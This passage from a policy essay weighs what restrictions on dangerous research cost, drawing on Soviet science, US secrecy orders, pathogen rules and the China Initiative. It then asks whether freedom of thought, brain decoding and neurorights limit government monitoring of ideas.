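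None of these studies measures how much better Soviet scientists would have done with more freedom. Two studies of other countries come closer, because they separate harms that occurred together in the Soviet Union. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), examined the First World War and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed. Scientists who had relied on the best foreign research then published fewer papers in top journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work than those who had relied on research at home. So isolation damages science even without terror or an official doctrine.

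A purge of scientists can reduce research output long after it ends. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared the Nazis' dismissal of Jewish and dissident scientists with the wartime bombing of German universities. Losing 10 per cent of its scientific talent reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely departments differed), and the loss lasted for decades. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect wore off.

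### How much was due to control?

The clearest test is to compare fields within the Soviet Union, since planning, shortages and travel restrictions affected all of them. The state arrested both physicists and geneticists, but it banned the central theory only in genetics, and of the two fields only genetics collapsed. It is therefore fair to attribute the sixteen-year gap in genetics and most of the ruin of economics to control of what scientists could think and teach.

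The low average output of the whole system is much harder to attribute to state control. According to Pendlebury's *Physics Stands Out As Foremost Field In Soviet Science*, Soviet scientists named the lack of laboratory equipment and computers as perhaps their greatest handicap. The success of Soviet mathematics, which needed neither, fits that explanation. But state control caused some of the shortages. Officials called cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, a "bourgeois pseudoscience" until the mid-1950s. Holloway also describes a bias against original ideas, which tended to get no support until somebody could show that Western scientists were doing similar work. Such a bias lets a country catch up efficiently but makes it unlikely to lead.

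Loren Graham, an MIT historian of Soviet science, concluded from its successes that "the support counted for more than the repression". In MIT Technology Review's *Peering in at Soviet Science*, he says the Soviet Union repressed science atrociously but funded it more generously, relative to its resources, than any country in history. His conclusion is persuasive for physics, rockets and mathematics but wrong for genetics, where Lysenko had both money and power. Graham makes this distinction himself in Issues in Science and Technology's *Science in the New Russia*, where he writes that the system worked poorly wherever second-rate scientists were in charge, as they were in biology for much of the period.

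Events after 1991 support him. Russian scientists gained freedom but lost most of their funding. By 2012 the former Soviet republics' share of the world's papers had fallen from 4.6 to 2.7 per cent, partly because many researchers had left and partly because China was publishing much more.

China is the best current test of Graham's argument. It spent more than 3.6 trillion yuan on research and development in 2024, about 2.7 per cent of its GDP. In the Nature Index, which divides credit for papers in leading science journals among the authors' institutions, China scored about 32,000 that year and the United States about 22,000. Yet Party secretaries outrank university presidents, the government blocks Google Scholar, and in 2020 it required official approval for papers on the origin of Covid-19.

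China also had Lysenkoists. Officials rehabilitated genetics in 1956, but soon afterwards geneticists suffered again, along with other scientists. Since the late 1970s the government has mostly left the content of natural science alone and has sent students abroad on a scale Soviet leaders would never have allowed, more than 700,000 in 2019 alone. So a country can evidently lead in much of science without political freedom, provided it pays well and its scientists can read, travel and contradict official theories of nature. The comparison can't show how much more a free China would discover. By 2025 its scientists had won only one Nobel prize in the sciences for work done on the mainland, but those prizes usually come decades after the work.

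### Control for loyalty, not for safety

A system for preventing dangerous research would probably need some of the milder Soviet tools, such as review before publication, lists of approved readers and security offices in laboratories, though it would not need a Lysenko or secret police who shoot biologists. Sergei Vavilov's complaint applies to the milder tools whatever their purpose, because scientists can't correct results they aren't allowed to see.

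In 1950 Stalin wrote that no science can flourish "without a battle of opinions", but he also held that the Central Committee could have its own position on scientific questions. Holloway asks how Stalin could then know he was right. An office that mistakenly banned a method of training AI would have a similar problem, because the people best able to show the mistake would be the ones it had forbidden to work on the method.

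The Soviet record is weak evidence about whether officials can spot dangerous ideas, because Soviet officials were looking for disloyalty and heresy. They did not stop dangerous research. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people and prepared smallpox and plague as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

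Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who ranks fifth on Garfield's list of most-cited Soviet scientists, was one of the programme's founders. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes how he persuaded the leadership in the early 1970s that molecular biology could produce new weapons. Military money helped rebuild the science that Lysenko had wrecked, and the censors, security departments and post-box addresses helped hide the work. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected during a trip to Paris in 1989.

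## What do research restrictions cost in open societies?

Soviet scientists faced terror and shortages as well as censorship, so their record is a poor guide to how much a milder rule would harm research. American controls since 1940 are easier to study because each affected some researchers but not others doing similar work, so economists can compare the two groups.

### Secret patents

An inventor who wants a patent must publish how the invention works, and in return gets a temporary monopoly on it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which the NSA used against two cryptographic inventions in 1978, lets the government withhold the patent and forbid disclosure. Patent examiners refer sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then risks a fine or prison for telling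 anyone about the invention. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. The US Patent and Trademark Office's notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest mainly prevents unlawful exports, while a stricter one treats the application like any other classified document.

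The Act applies even to people who have never worked for the government. They can't easily tell in advance whether it will affect them, because the list of sensitive topics is secret. The last readable version, from 1971, included solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). Inventors can claim compensation, but a congressional report in 1980 called this right "more illusory than real". One pair of inventors who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

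At the end of the 2024 fiscal year, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies had imposed 356 new ones that year, up from 45 in 2020. *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* gives the latest count, 6,543 for 2025. Of the 102 new orders included in that count, 18 applied to private inventors, and most of the others cover work by the government or its contractors. The patent office expects to receive only about five petitions a year to have an order lifted.

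During the Second World War, the patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one application in 25, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. The wartime orders covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and much else with civilian uses, and the government lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that date to measure the effects of secrecy, since an invention filed in 1940 could have been secret for five years and one filed in 1945 for only a few months.

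Gross compared secret patents with others of the same type and year. Among firms without government research contracts, longer secrecy made it less likely that any later patent would cite the invention. That likelihood differed by about 13 percentage points between 1940 and 1945 filings. The effect appeared mainly in inventions from three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-up work rather than prevented it permanently. Gross found no such effect among contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with one another.

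Some firms also moved away from fields where their patent applications had been secret. Compared with its pre-war record, a firm whose wartime applications in a field were all secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than one with almost no secret applications. The effect was much larger for small firms, and most of it persisted to 1960. Secrecy also kept products off the market. Chemical terms from secret patents were almost absent from Du Pont's catalogues for 1944 and 1946, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from other patents.

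Gross is one of the few researchers to have also looked for a benefit. He traced technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Words from secret patents appeared in books no more often than words from other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. The secrecy orders seem to have kept the inventions out of print, though counting words in books can't detect espionage such as Klaus Fuchs's reports to Moscow.

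The costs are uncertain too. Patents began listing the earlier patents they cite only in 1947, so Gross could not trace follow-up work from before then. A firm that stopped patenting may have kept inventing in secret. The most heavily affected fields grew quickly both before and after the war, so the total loss may have been small.

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied peacetime secrecy orders. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they counted citations to the earlier patents on which the secret inventions had built. They matched 505 of these earlier patents with 1,244 similar ones whose successors had not been secret. While the orders were in force, the 505 patents received 1.35 fewer citations each, against an average of 3.31, a shortfall of 41 per cent. A statistical method better suited to counts gave a shortfall of 29 per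 cent. The patents did not make up the loss within five years after the orders were lifted.

Orders shorter than a year, which delayed nothing because the patents would not yet have been public anyway, had no measurable effect. This suggests that the decline after longer orders wasn't just due to differences between sensitive and ordinary fields that matching missed. The decline also appeared among companies that did no defence research, so it doesn't just reflect defence contractors moving their work into secrecy. The study covers only orders that the government later lifted, and the inventions the government still considers dangerous might have had more or fewer successors.

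### Pathogens after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories to register if they held listed dangerous microbes or toxins, made staff undergo FBI checks, and barred some people, including citizens of certain countries, from access to these agents.

Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2010) looked for the effects of research restrictions in the literature on anthrax and Ebola. After 2002, both fields had more papers, more new authors and more institutions involved, although the researchers had expected damage. Collaboration with foreigners grew in anthrax research and shrank in Ebola research. The worst change was in efficiency. According to *Pathogen Security*, a review of the rules, American anthrax researchers went from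 17 papers per million dollars of funding to 3, and Ebola researchers from 14 to 6.

The number of papers per million dollars also fell for an unregulated microbe used as a comparison, from 26 to 17. The cost per paper therefore rose 5.7-fold for anthrax, 2.3-fold for Ebola and 1.5-fold for the unregulated microbe. Dividing the first two figures by the third leaves increases of about 3.7-fold and 1.5-fold that the general trend doesn't explain.

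Even these estimates of what the rules cost are probably too high. Congress greatly increased spending on biodefence after the attacks, and much of the money went into new laboratories, vaccines and newcomers who needed years to publish anything. Separating the effect of the money from that of the rules would have required studying a microbe for which only the funding or only the rules had changed.

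Dias and colleagues did not measure whether the rules made anyone safer. The FBI later concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory who had authorised access to anthrax. Background checks are more reliable for keeping out strangers than for identifying a trusted colleague who becomes dangerous.

### When a conversation is an export

American export law already regulates some conversations. Under the "deemed export" rule, explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An engineer in Ohio who describes a controlled manufacturing process to an Iranian colleague may need the same licence as one who mails the plans to Tehran. Permanent residents and people with asylum are exempt.

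Universities could hardly function under this rule without the exemption for fundamental research. It covers work in science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as long as they have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. A professor who signs a contract letting a sponsor veto papers can lose the exemption. It also doesn't cover a company's confidential data or controlled equipment sent abroad.

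In 2009 a judge sentenced John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, to four years in prison under the arms-export law for giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from an Air Force contract on drones. The exemption for research intended for publication did not protect that work. The exemption makes the present system tolerable, but it also makes the system nearly useless against dangerous ideas, since a scientist who intends to publish an idea may tell it to anyone. A government that wanted to guard ideas would have to narrow the exemption.

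### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It led to the conviction of some spies, including a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to obtain jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. But many of the cases against academics concerned undeclared links with Chinese institutions rather than stolen secrets, and several failed. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, a year after his arrest. The department ended the programme in February 2022. NIH ran its own investigations over the same period, and *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists investigated had lost their jobs.

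Ruixue Jia, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues (2024) measured how the NIH investigations affected scientists who were mostly not under investigation themselves. They used the publications of more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare those who had collaborated with scientists in China with those who had collaborated with scientists in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the output of those with collaborators in China fell relative to that of the others, especially when papers were weighted by citations. The decline was larger in fields that had relied more on Chinese collaborators.

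*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn et al., 2024) estimates that ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States became 2 to 6 per cent less productive as tensions with China rose. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to choose an American doctoral programme, and more likely to go to another English-speaking country.

In both studies, the effect of the investigations is hard to separate from other changes. Tariffs, visa restrictions and hostility towards Chinese people all increased in the same years, and the pandemic then closed laboratories and borders. The comparison with other international collaborators controls only for what affected both groups equally. The loss of a few per cent is modest, though it falls on a large group of scientists, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong.

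### Costs that leave no record

A count of papers misses research that nobody started. In a survey of about 1,300 US-based academics of Chinese descent in the winter of 2021–22, Yu Xie of Princeton and colleagues found that 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. The most worried people may have been the most likely to respond, and many who think about leaving never go. But the same researchers found that departures of such scientists had risen by about 75 per cent after the China Initiative began, and that two thirds of those who left went to China. A restriction meant to keep knowledge from a rival works against its purpose if it drives people with that knowledge to move there.

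Lost defensive research is even harder to count. Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, the microbiologist who later helped warn about mirror life, suggested in 2010 that the pathogen rules might leave society more vulnerable by obstructing research on treatments and vaccines. NIH exempted nearly half the projects that the 2014 gain-of-function pause had halted, evidently because it saw a danger in stopping them. In October 2001, Iowa State University destroyed its decades-old collection of anthrax strains rather than guard it. Investigators were then trying to trace the strain in the anthrax letters, and nobody can now find out whether the collection would have helped.

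### A break-even sum

A restriction is worth having if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe without the restriction, *L* the loss if it happens, *f* the fraction of the risk that the restriction removes, and *C* its yearly cost. The restriction is worth having if *pLf* > *C*, so the break-even chance is *C*/(*fL*).

Suppose an engineered pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion, roughly the output lost to Covid-19. A narrow rule that stops 100 projects a year, each worth $1 million to society, costs $100 million a year. If it removes 5 per cent of the risk, it breaks even when the yearly chance of the pandemic is 1 in 5,000. If a ban on the whole field costs $100 billion a year in lost medicine and knowledge but removes half the risk, it breaks even at 1 in 50. These inputs are illustrative, and the table changes only the chance of the pandemic.

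| Yearly chance of the pandemic | Yearly saving from the narrow rule, which costs $100 million | Yearly saving from the ban, which costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | $50 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $5 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $50 billion | $500 billion |

The narrow rule is worthwhile in the last three rows, and the ban only in the last. If the narrow rule already exists, the ban's only added benefit is the extra 45 per cent of the risk it removes, which raises its break-even chance slightly, to 1 in 45.

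The most important unknown is the chance of catastrophe. Economists' estimates of the cost of secrecy differ by a factor of perhaps three or four, which moves the break-even point by the same factor. But the ten-year forecasts of a biological attack that Boddie, Watson and colleagues collected differed by a factor of 100. If the $10 trillion pandemic had a 1 per cent chance per decade, or about 1 in 1,000 a year, the narrow rule would return five times its cost, while the ban would return only a twentieth of its cost. At 50 per cent per decade, or about 7 per cent a year, even the ban would return more than three times its cost.

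The fraction of risk removed is the next largest unknown, and for a broad ban it could be negative. Suppose a natural pandemic does $10 trillion of damage once a century, and the banned research would have reduced that damage by a tenth. Losing the research costs an expected $10 billion a year. If the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic is 1 in 1,000, the ban prevents only $5 billion of expected damage a year, so it makes the world less safe even before counting its other costs.

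A halt to AI research would cost much more, and the loss it is meant to prevent is also much larger. Suppose a halt costs 1 per cent of world output, or about $1.3 trillion a year, and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8.3 billion people. If each life is valued at $1 million, the halt breaks even when the risk without it is about 1 in 3,300 a year. If it costs 10 per cent of output, the break-even risk is 1 in 330. Serious people put the risk well above or well below both figures, and they can't settle the disagreement using records of past catastrophes.

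Counting future generations makes the potential loss so large that almost any probability above zero would justify almost any ban. Judge Warren's reasoning in the *Progressive* case had the same defect. The calculation is useful only if someone can defend an estimate of the probability, and it gives a government that wants a ban a strong motive to exaggerate that estimate.

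## Is freedom of thought an absolute limit on such oversight?

The break-even calculations weigh lost research against lives saved. International human rights law similarly lets governments weigh speech, privacy and scientific freedom against public safety, but not freedom of thought. Lawyers call inner thought and belief, as distinct from their outward expression, the *forum internum*. If its protection is absolute, no estimate of a catastrophe could justify a government intruding on it.

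### What the treaties protect

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN adopted in 1966, gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and lets states limit only the outward practice of a religion or belief. Article 4 allows a government to suspend many of its obligations under the treaty in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but Article 18 is one of the few it may never suspend. In *General Comment No. 22* (1993), an official reading of Article 18, the UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the treaty, adds that the article covers thoughts on all matters and that nobody can be compelled to reveal them.

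Scientific freedom has weaker protection than freedom of thought. Article 15 of the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) commits states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research", but another article lets them limit it.

| Freedom | Article | Limits a state may impose | Can a state suspend it in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
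| Thought | 18, civil and political covenant | None | No |
| Seeking and sharing ideas | 19, same covenant | Those set by law and necessary for other people's rights, national security, public order, health or morals | Yes |
| Privacy of home and correspondence | 17, same covenant | Any that are neither arbitrary nor unlawful | Yes |
| Scientific research | 15, economic and social covenant | Those set by law, compatible with the right, and solely for the general welfare | The treaty has no emergency clause |

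A government that censored papers, inspected laboratories or read researchers' mail would therefore be limiting freedoms that the treaties allow it to limit, if it could justify the measures. Even under the American "born secret" doctrine, which classifies an idea from the moment someone has it, the crime is communicating the idea, so a physicist who worked out how to build a bomb and told nobody would not have broken the law.

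The United States and China would lead MIRI's proposed halt to AI research. The United States has ratified only the civil and political covenant, which its courts cannot apply directly. China has ratified only the economic and social covenant, so Article 18 of the civil and political covenant doesn't bind it as a treaty obligation.

### Four elements of a neglected right

The fullest official account of the right is *Freedom of thought* (2021), by Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief. It identifies four possible elements of the right, each of which would affect a government trying to guard dangerous ideas.

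- Nobody may force a person to reveal thoughts. Read literally, this would prevent an inspector from making a researcher say whether he or she had thought of a cheaper way to train AI.
- Nobody may punish a person for thoughts, including thoughts that the authorities have inferred, rightly or wrongly, from behaviour.
- Nobody may alter a person's thoughts by coercion, by acting directly on the brain without consent, or by manipulation. A state could not erase a dangerous idea from someone's memory, if that ever became possible. Researchers have so far created artificial memories in mice.
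- States may also have a duty to provide conditions in which people can think freely, such as access to information. Some of the people Shaheed consulted feared that governments would use this duty to justify propaganda.

Courts have hardly tested the right to freedom of thought. More than 100 national constitutions recognise it, but Shaheed found only one possible case in which the Human Rights Committee had applied it. That case, decided in 2003, concerned Yong-Joo Kang, a South Korean who had spent 13 years in solitary confinement under a system that pressed prisoners to renounce communist beliefs. Judges long assumed that the right did not need defending. In 1942 Frank Murphy, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in a dissent that even "the most tyrannical government is powerless to control the inward workings of the mind".

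### Where the *forum internum* ends

Much thinking takes place partly outside the head. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man with memory loss who writes down every address he needs and looks it up when he goes out. They argued that his notebook serves as his memory and is therefore part of his mind, provided that he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what it contains.

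In Nautilus' *Who Controls Your Thoughts*, the neuropsychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones argues from this view that laws protecting free thought must also cover thinking outside the head, such as a written to-do list or a brainstorming session with a friend. Others, including the human-rights lawyer Susie Alegre, made similar submissions to Shaheed, some of which extended the protection to diaries and search histories.

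A draft proof has a good claim to count as thought. Few mathematicians can do a long proof in their heads, so the lines on the page are steps in their reasoning rather than a report of it. But the draft fails Clark and Chalmers's third condition, because its author doesn't trust it yet. A private notebook of settled results meets all three conditions, at least for someone who relies on it constantly. A search history has a weaker claim, because the person rarely consults it and a company holds it, though it often reveals very intimate details of what they have wondered about.

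A conversation with an AI is the hardest of the four to classify. It works much like McCarthy-Jones's brainstorming session, and many people now do their early thinking this way. But the user has also communicated with a company, and the model may have supplied the important step. If such conversations had absolute protection, no government could require companies to screen them for help with biological weapons, which is a large consequence to draw from a philosophical argument about a notebook.

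*Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues, 2022) describes how three lawyers read Article 18 much more narrowly. Karl Josef Partsch limits "thought" to political and social matters. C. D. de Jong limits it mainly to views that have a major effect on how a person lives, for instance about philosophy, politics or science. Malcolm Evans equates it with conscience, and warns that a wide reading could forbid ordinary advertising, because advertisers try to change people's thoughts. On Partsch's reading or Evans's, Article 18 would probably not have protected Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, even before he told anyone.

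The drafting history of the right to freedom of thought counts against excluding scientific ideas from it. During the drafting of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which first set out the right, delegates gave the suppression of scientists as a typical violation. The Soviet delegate was among them, according to Shaheed, although his government banned genetics that same year, 1948.

The history gives less support for extending absolute protection to notebooks and searches. Shaheed notes that they already have qualified protection under the right to privacy, and that making it absolute would cause difficulties for the justice system. Police with a warrant read suspects' diaries, and prosecutors use them to prove intent. Britain goes further than most countries. Its Terrorism Act does not punish a chemist for thinking of a new explosive, but it makes it a crime to write the idea down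 without a reasonable excuse, such as academic research. The offence covers any information likely to be useful to a terrorist, has included viewing it online since 2019, and carries up to 15 years in prison.

### Wide or absolute

The more freedom of thought covers, the harder it is to treat as absolute. Even a right that covers only what is in a person's head conflicts with existing practice, since courts compel witnesses to say what they know about a crime, as Ligthart and colleagues point out. Psychiatrists in many countries may also give antipsychotic drugs to patients who refuse them, often to change a delusional belief. If Article 18 covers every thought and allows no exceptions, these practices are illegal, which hardly any government believes.

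One solution is to allow a few exceptions. Christoph Bublitz, one of Ligthart's co-authors, would allow treatment that restores the ability to think in a person unable to decide, provided it is in the patient's interest, nothing milder would work, and it does not impose political or moral values. His exception would not cover reading a suspect's memory, because the purpose would be to solve or prevent a crime. McCarthy-Jones, who would extend the right to cover to-do lists, would consider going further than Bublitz and letting a judge issue a warrant for a mental search, which would make the right less than absolute.

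Ligthart and colleagues would protect most mental privacy under the ordinary right to privacy, which already permits justified exceptions, and reserve absolute protection for the most important interests, such as not having to disclose one's political opinions. This is the most convincing reading of current law. Under it, a government may monitor notes, searches and chats only if it can justify doing so. No court has had to decide whether absolute protection covers a scientific idea that exists only in someone's head.

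### What brain decoding can do

For most of history, governments could respect the core of freedom of thought without effort, because nobody could read a mind. That is changing, though the best results depend on the person's cooperation. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin trained a decoder for each of three volunteers, who each spent 16 hours in a brain scanner listening to stories. The decoders then recovered the gist of new stories but seldom the exact words. When a speaker said she didn't have her driving licence yet, the decoder produced a statement that she had not started to learn to drive. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and volunteers could defeat their own decoder by counting or silently naming animals. By 2025, Tang and Huth had cut the time a new person needed in the scanner to about an hour.

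Implanted electrodes give far better results. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that an implant correctly decoded about 97 per cent of the words that a man with motor neurone disease was trying to say. He wanted those words to be heard, but a Stanford team in 2025 studied something closer to private thought. Four people severely paralysed by disease or stroke imagined saying sentences, and the decoder got up to 74 per cent of the words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. It also picked up some numbers when the participants counted silently, although nobody had asked them to use words. When they thought freely, it produced mostly gibberish. As a safeguard, the team added a mental password to switch the decoder on, which the system recognised more than 98 per cent of the time.

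Equipment outside the skull is much less accurate than implants. Researchers at Meta recorded the brain activity of 35 volunteers as they typed, and reported in 2025 that their decoder got an average of 32 per cent of the characters wrong with a room-sized magnetic scanner and 67 per cent wrong with scalp electrodes, the kind of sensor in consumer headsets.

Some claims about reading thoughts from the brain have been too strong. Shaheed cited a study that reported up to 91 per cent accuracy in identifying suicidal thoughts from brain scans, but it was retracted in 2023 after other scientists showed that its data selection had inflated the figure. An inaccurate test can still do harm. An Indian court accepted a brain test as evidence that a murder defendant was lying about her memories, and sentenced her to life in prison.

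None of these experiments extracted an unfamiliar scientific idea from somebody who wanted to hide it. That is much harder than recognising words, because the decoder has to be trained on examples of how a particular person's brain represents a thought, and nobody has examples of a new thought. For now, a government looking for dangerous ideas would learn far more from people's messages.

### The neurorights movement

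The prospect of better decoders led some scientists and lawyers to propose "neurorights", new rights protecting the brain and mental data. In 2017 the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno proposed four: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity, the last of which protects a person's sense of identity. Later that year the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues argued in *Nature* that brain data should stay private unless people choose to share it, and that governments should strictly regulate its sale.

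In October 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to require that the law especially protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had promoted the change, later bought a headset from the American company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. He found that he couldn't export his own recordings without a paid account and that the company kept them on its servers. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device. It held that using customers' data for research required their specific consent, even if the company had removed their names.

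Colorado and California added brain data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use on children and warns employers against monitoring workers' brains. The rules were therefore still fragmented by 2026, and the American ones mainly govern what companies do with customers' data rather than what a security agency may do in an emergency.

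Bublitz objects that the new rights are mostly unnecessary because existing rights to privacy, mental integrity and freedom of thought already cover the brain. He also argues that adding vaguely defined rights could weaken the existing ones. Supporters of the new rights usually reply that general rights have achieved little in practice. In 2024 Yuste's foundation reviewed the policies of 30 companies selling brain devices to consumers and found that 29 appeared to have access to customers' brain data with no meaningful limits. The Chilean case supports both sides, since the judges relied on both the new clause and the older right to privacy.

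Neither side's position would do much to prevent a search for dangerous ideas. California's law expressly excludes information that a company infers from other sources, so it protects a brain recording but not a guess about the same thought based on someone's search history. If the purpose is to protect thinking, it makes little sense to protect only brain recordings, which are the hardest source to read.

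### Why not punish a thought?

Almost all legal systems accept that the state must not punish mere thoughts, but the usual reasons for this are weaker than they seem. The legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow examines them in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018). For example, a firm intention to kill makes a killing more likely, and forming one is already wrong, which undermines the argument that thoughts are harmless.

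Another argument is that nobody can prove a thought, but Mendlow replies that courts do so regularly. An American carjacking law requires an intention to kill or seriously injure the driver if necessary, and the Supreme Court upheld one conviction in which an accomplice's account of the plan proved that intention. Words can be better evidence than actions. A man who lights a match beside a haystack may want to burn it down or to smoke his pipe, and a believable confession settles the matter. Mendlow accepts that a law against thoughts would encourage intrusive policing and forced confessions. Those are strong reasons against having such a law, but they don't show that it would wrong every person it punished.

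His own explanation combines two principles. The first is a right to mental integrity, which forbids others to manipulate a person's mind directly and by force. The second, which he calls the Enforceability Constraint, is that a state may punish only the kinds of wrongdoing it would be entitled to stop by direct force. Burglary meets this condition because police may seize a burglar's arm. But police could stop a thought by force only by manipulating the thinker's mind, which the first principle forbids, so the state may not punish the thought.

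The argument would apply even to a perfectly accurate brain scanner. Its weak point is the first principle. If preventing a catastrophe could justify forcibly removing an idea from someone's head, the second principle would no longer rule out punishing the person for having it.

Monitoring what people know is also different from monitoring what they intend. Jordan Wallace-Wolf makes a related distinction in *Think Again*, whose abstract appeared on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, between beliefs, which contribute to the sincere exchange of ideas and don't aim at action, and intentions, which do aim at action. Someone who merely knows how to make a weapon that is easy to build hasn't decided to do anything and may be horrified by the knowledge. That person is dangerous only in the way that the owner of a dangerous object is, but can't surrender the knowledge as an owner could surrender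 the object.

Courts have found ways around the rule against punishing thoughts. A convicted sex offender in Lafayette, Indiana, had sexual thoughts about children while watching them in a park, went home without approaching them, and later told others about it. The city banned him from all its parks. In 2003 an appeals panel held that the ban punished pure thought, but the full court reversed the next year, reasoning that the city had acted because he went to the park. Mendlow's *Thoughts, Crimes, and Thought Crimes* suggests that the law may often punish thought this way, under some terrorism and hate-crime statutes that officially punish conduct. Almost any idea leads to some act, such as opening a journal, so a determined prosecutor could usually find one.

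### If one person's knowledge could kill millions

Suppose anyone who read a certain sentence could kill ten million people with things found in a kitchen, and one person in a million would do it, which is roughly the figure Bostrom thinks plausible. Each person who learns the sentence then adds ten expected deaths. If a million people know it, the chance that at least one uses it is about 63 per cent. May the state act against people simply because they know the sentence?

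Most moral theories imply that freedom of thought may be overridden at some point. Ligthart and colleagues observe that the main ways of defending rights (by their consequences, by what people would agree to in a fair contract, or by widely shared intuitions) tend to support rights that give way to avert a catastrophe. Kant's ethics is the best-known exception, and most people reject its conclusion that one may not lie even to save someone from a murderer. Under the alternative, which philosophers call threshold deontology, a right holds against ordinary gains in welfare but yields when enough lives are at stake.

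The kitchen weapon example shows a problem with that view. If the threshold is a thousand lives, no individual who knows the sentence reaches it, because each adds only ten expected deaths, but the million people who know it easily pass it together. A government that counted the total could lock them all up, although on average only one of them would ever have used the weapon.

Its defenders could call this quarantine rather than punishment. New York confined Mary Mallon, a cook who carried typhoid without being ill, for about 26 years, although no court had convicted her of a crime. But a doctor can test for typhoid without asking what the patient thinks. To find the people who know the sentence, the state would also have to search the minds of people who do not. If a thousand people in a world of 8.3 billion knew it, a test that was right 99 per cent of the time would find 990 of them and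 wrongly flag 83 million others.

Quarantine would also silence the people best placed to help. Szilard had to think of the chain reaction before he could warn anyone about it. People need to be able to consider a terrible idea in private for long enough to find out whether it is true. If they could lose their freedom just for knowing it, they would tell nobody, including the authorities. Heavy penalties could even encourage people to use the idea, because, as the philosopher Herbert Morris pointed out in the 1960s, someone already liable to punishment for an intention has less reason not to carry it out.

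A middle view is that compulsory monitoring infringes the right even if no punishment follows. The UN Human Rights Committee's statement that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts supports this view, because it applies whatever the state does with those thoughts. Shaheed also reports concern that people under close surveillance may change what they read and eventually what they think. On this view, a state could read what people publish and, with a warrant, what they write to one another, but could never require a brain scan. Bostrom's freedom tag would be a borderline case. It would record only outward behaviour, but that would include every note and muttered calculation, and people could not take it off to think.

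The middle view is right about compulsion, because the search would harm billions of people who have no dangerous idea. But it doesn't settle whether the right to freedom of thought could ever be overridden. Mendlow holds that torture is unjust in itself, so every act of it involves a grave moral sacrifice, even if some extreme emergency supposedly justified it. One can say the same of forcing open a mind. The sentence in the kitchen would then be a reason to do a real wrong, and the victim would have a just complaint.

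Israel's Supreme Court turned a similar idea into a rule in 1999. It held that the security service had no authority to use physical force in interrogations, but that an investigator who used it to prevent an imminent attack might plead necessity at a later trial. Critics say that investigators came to treat the defence as permission. Even so, such a rule suits the hard case better than a written exception. It leaves some room for an official who faces one suspect, strong evidence and very little time, and who is willing to answer for the decision in court. It would not authorise a standing programme to search everyone's thoughts, because a government that runs one every day has time to ask permission.

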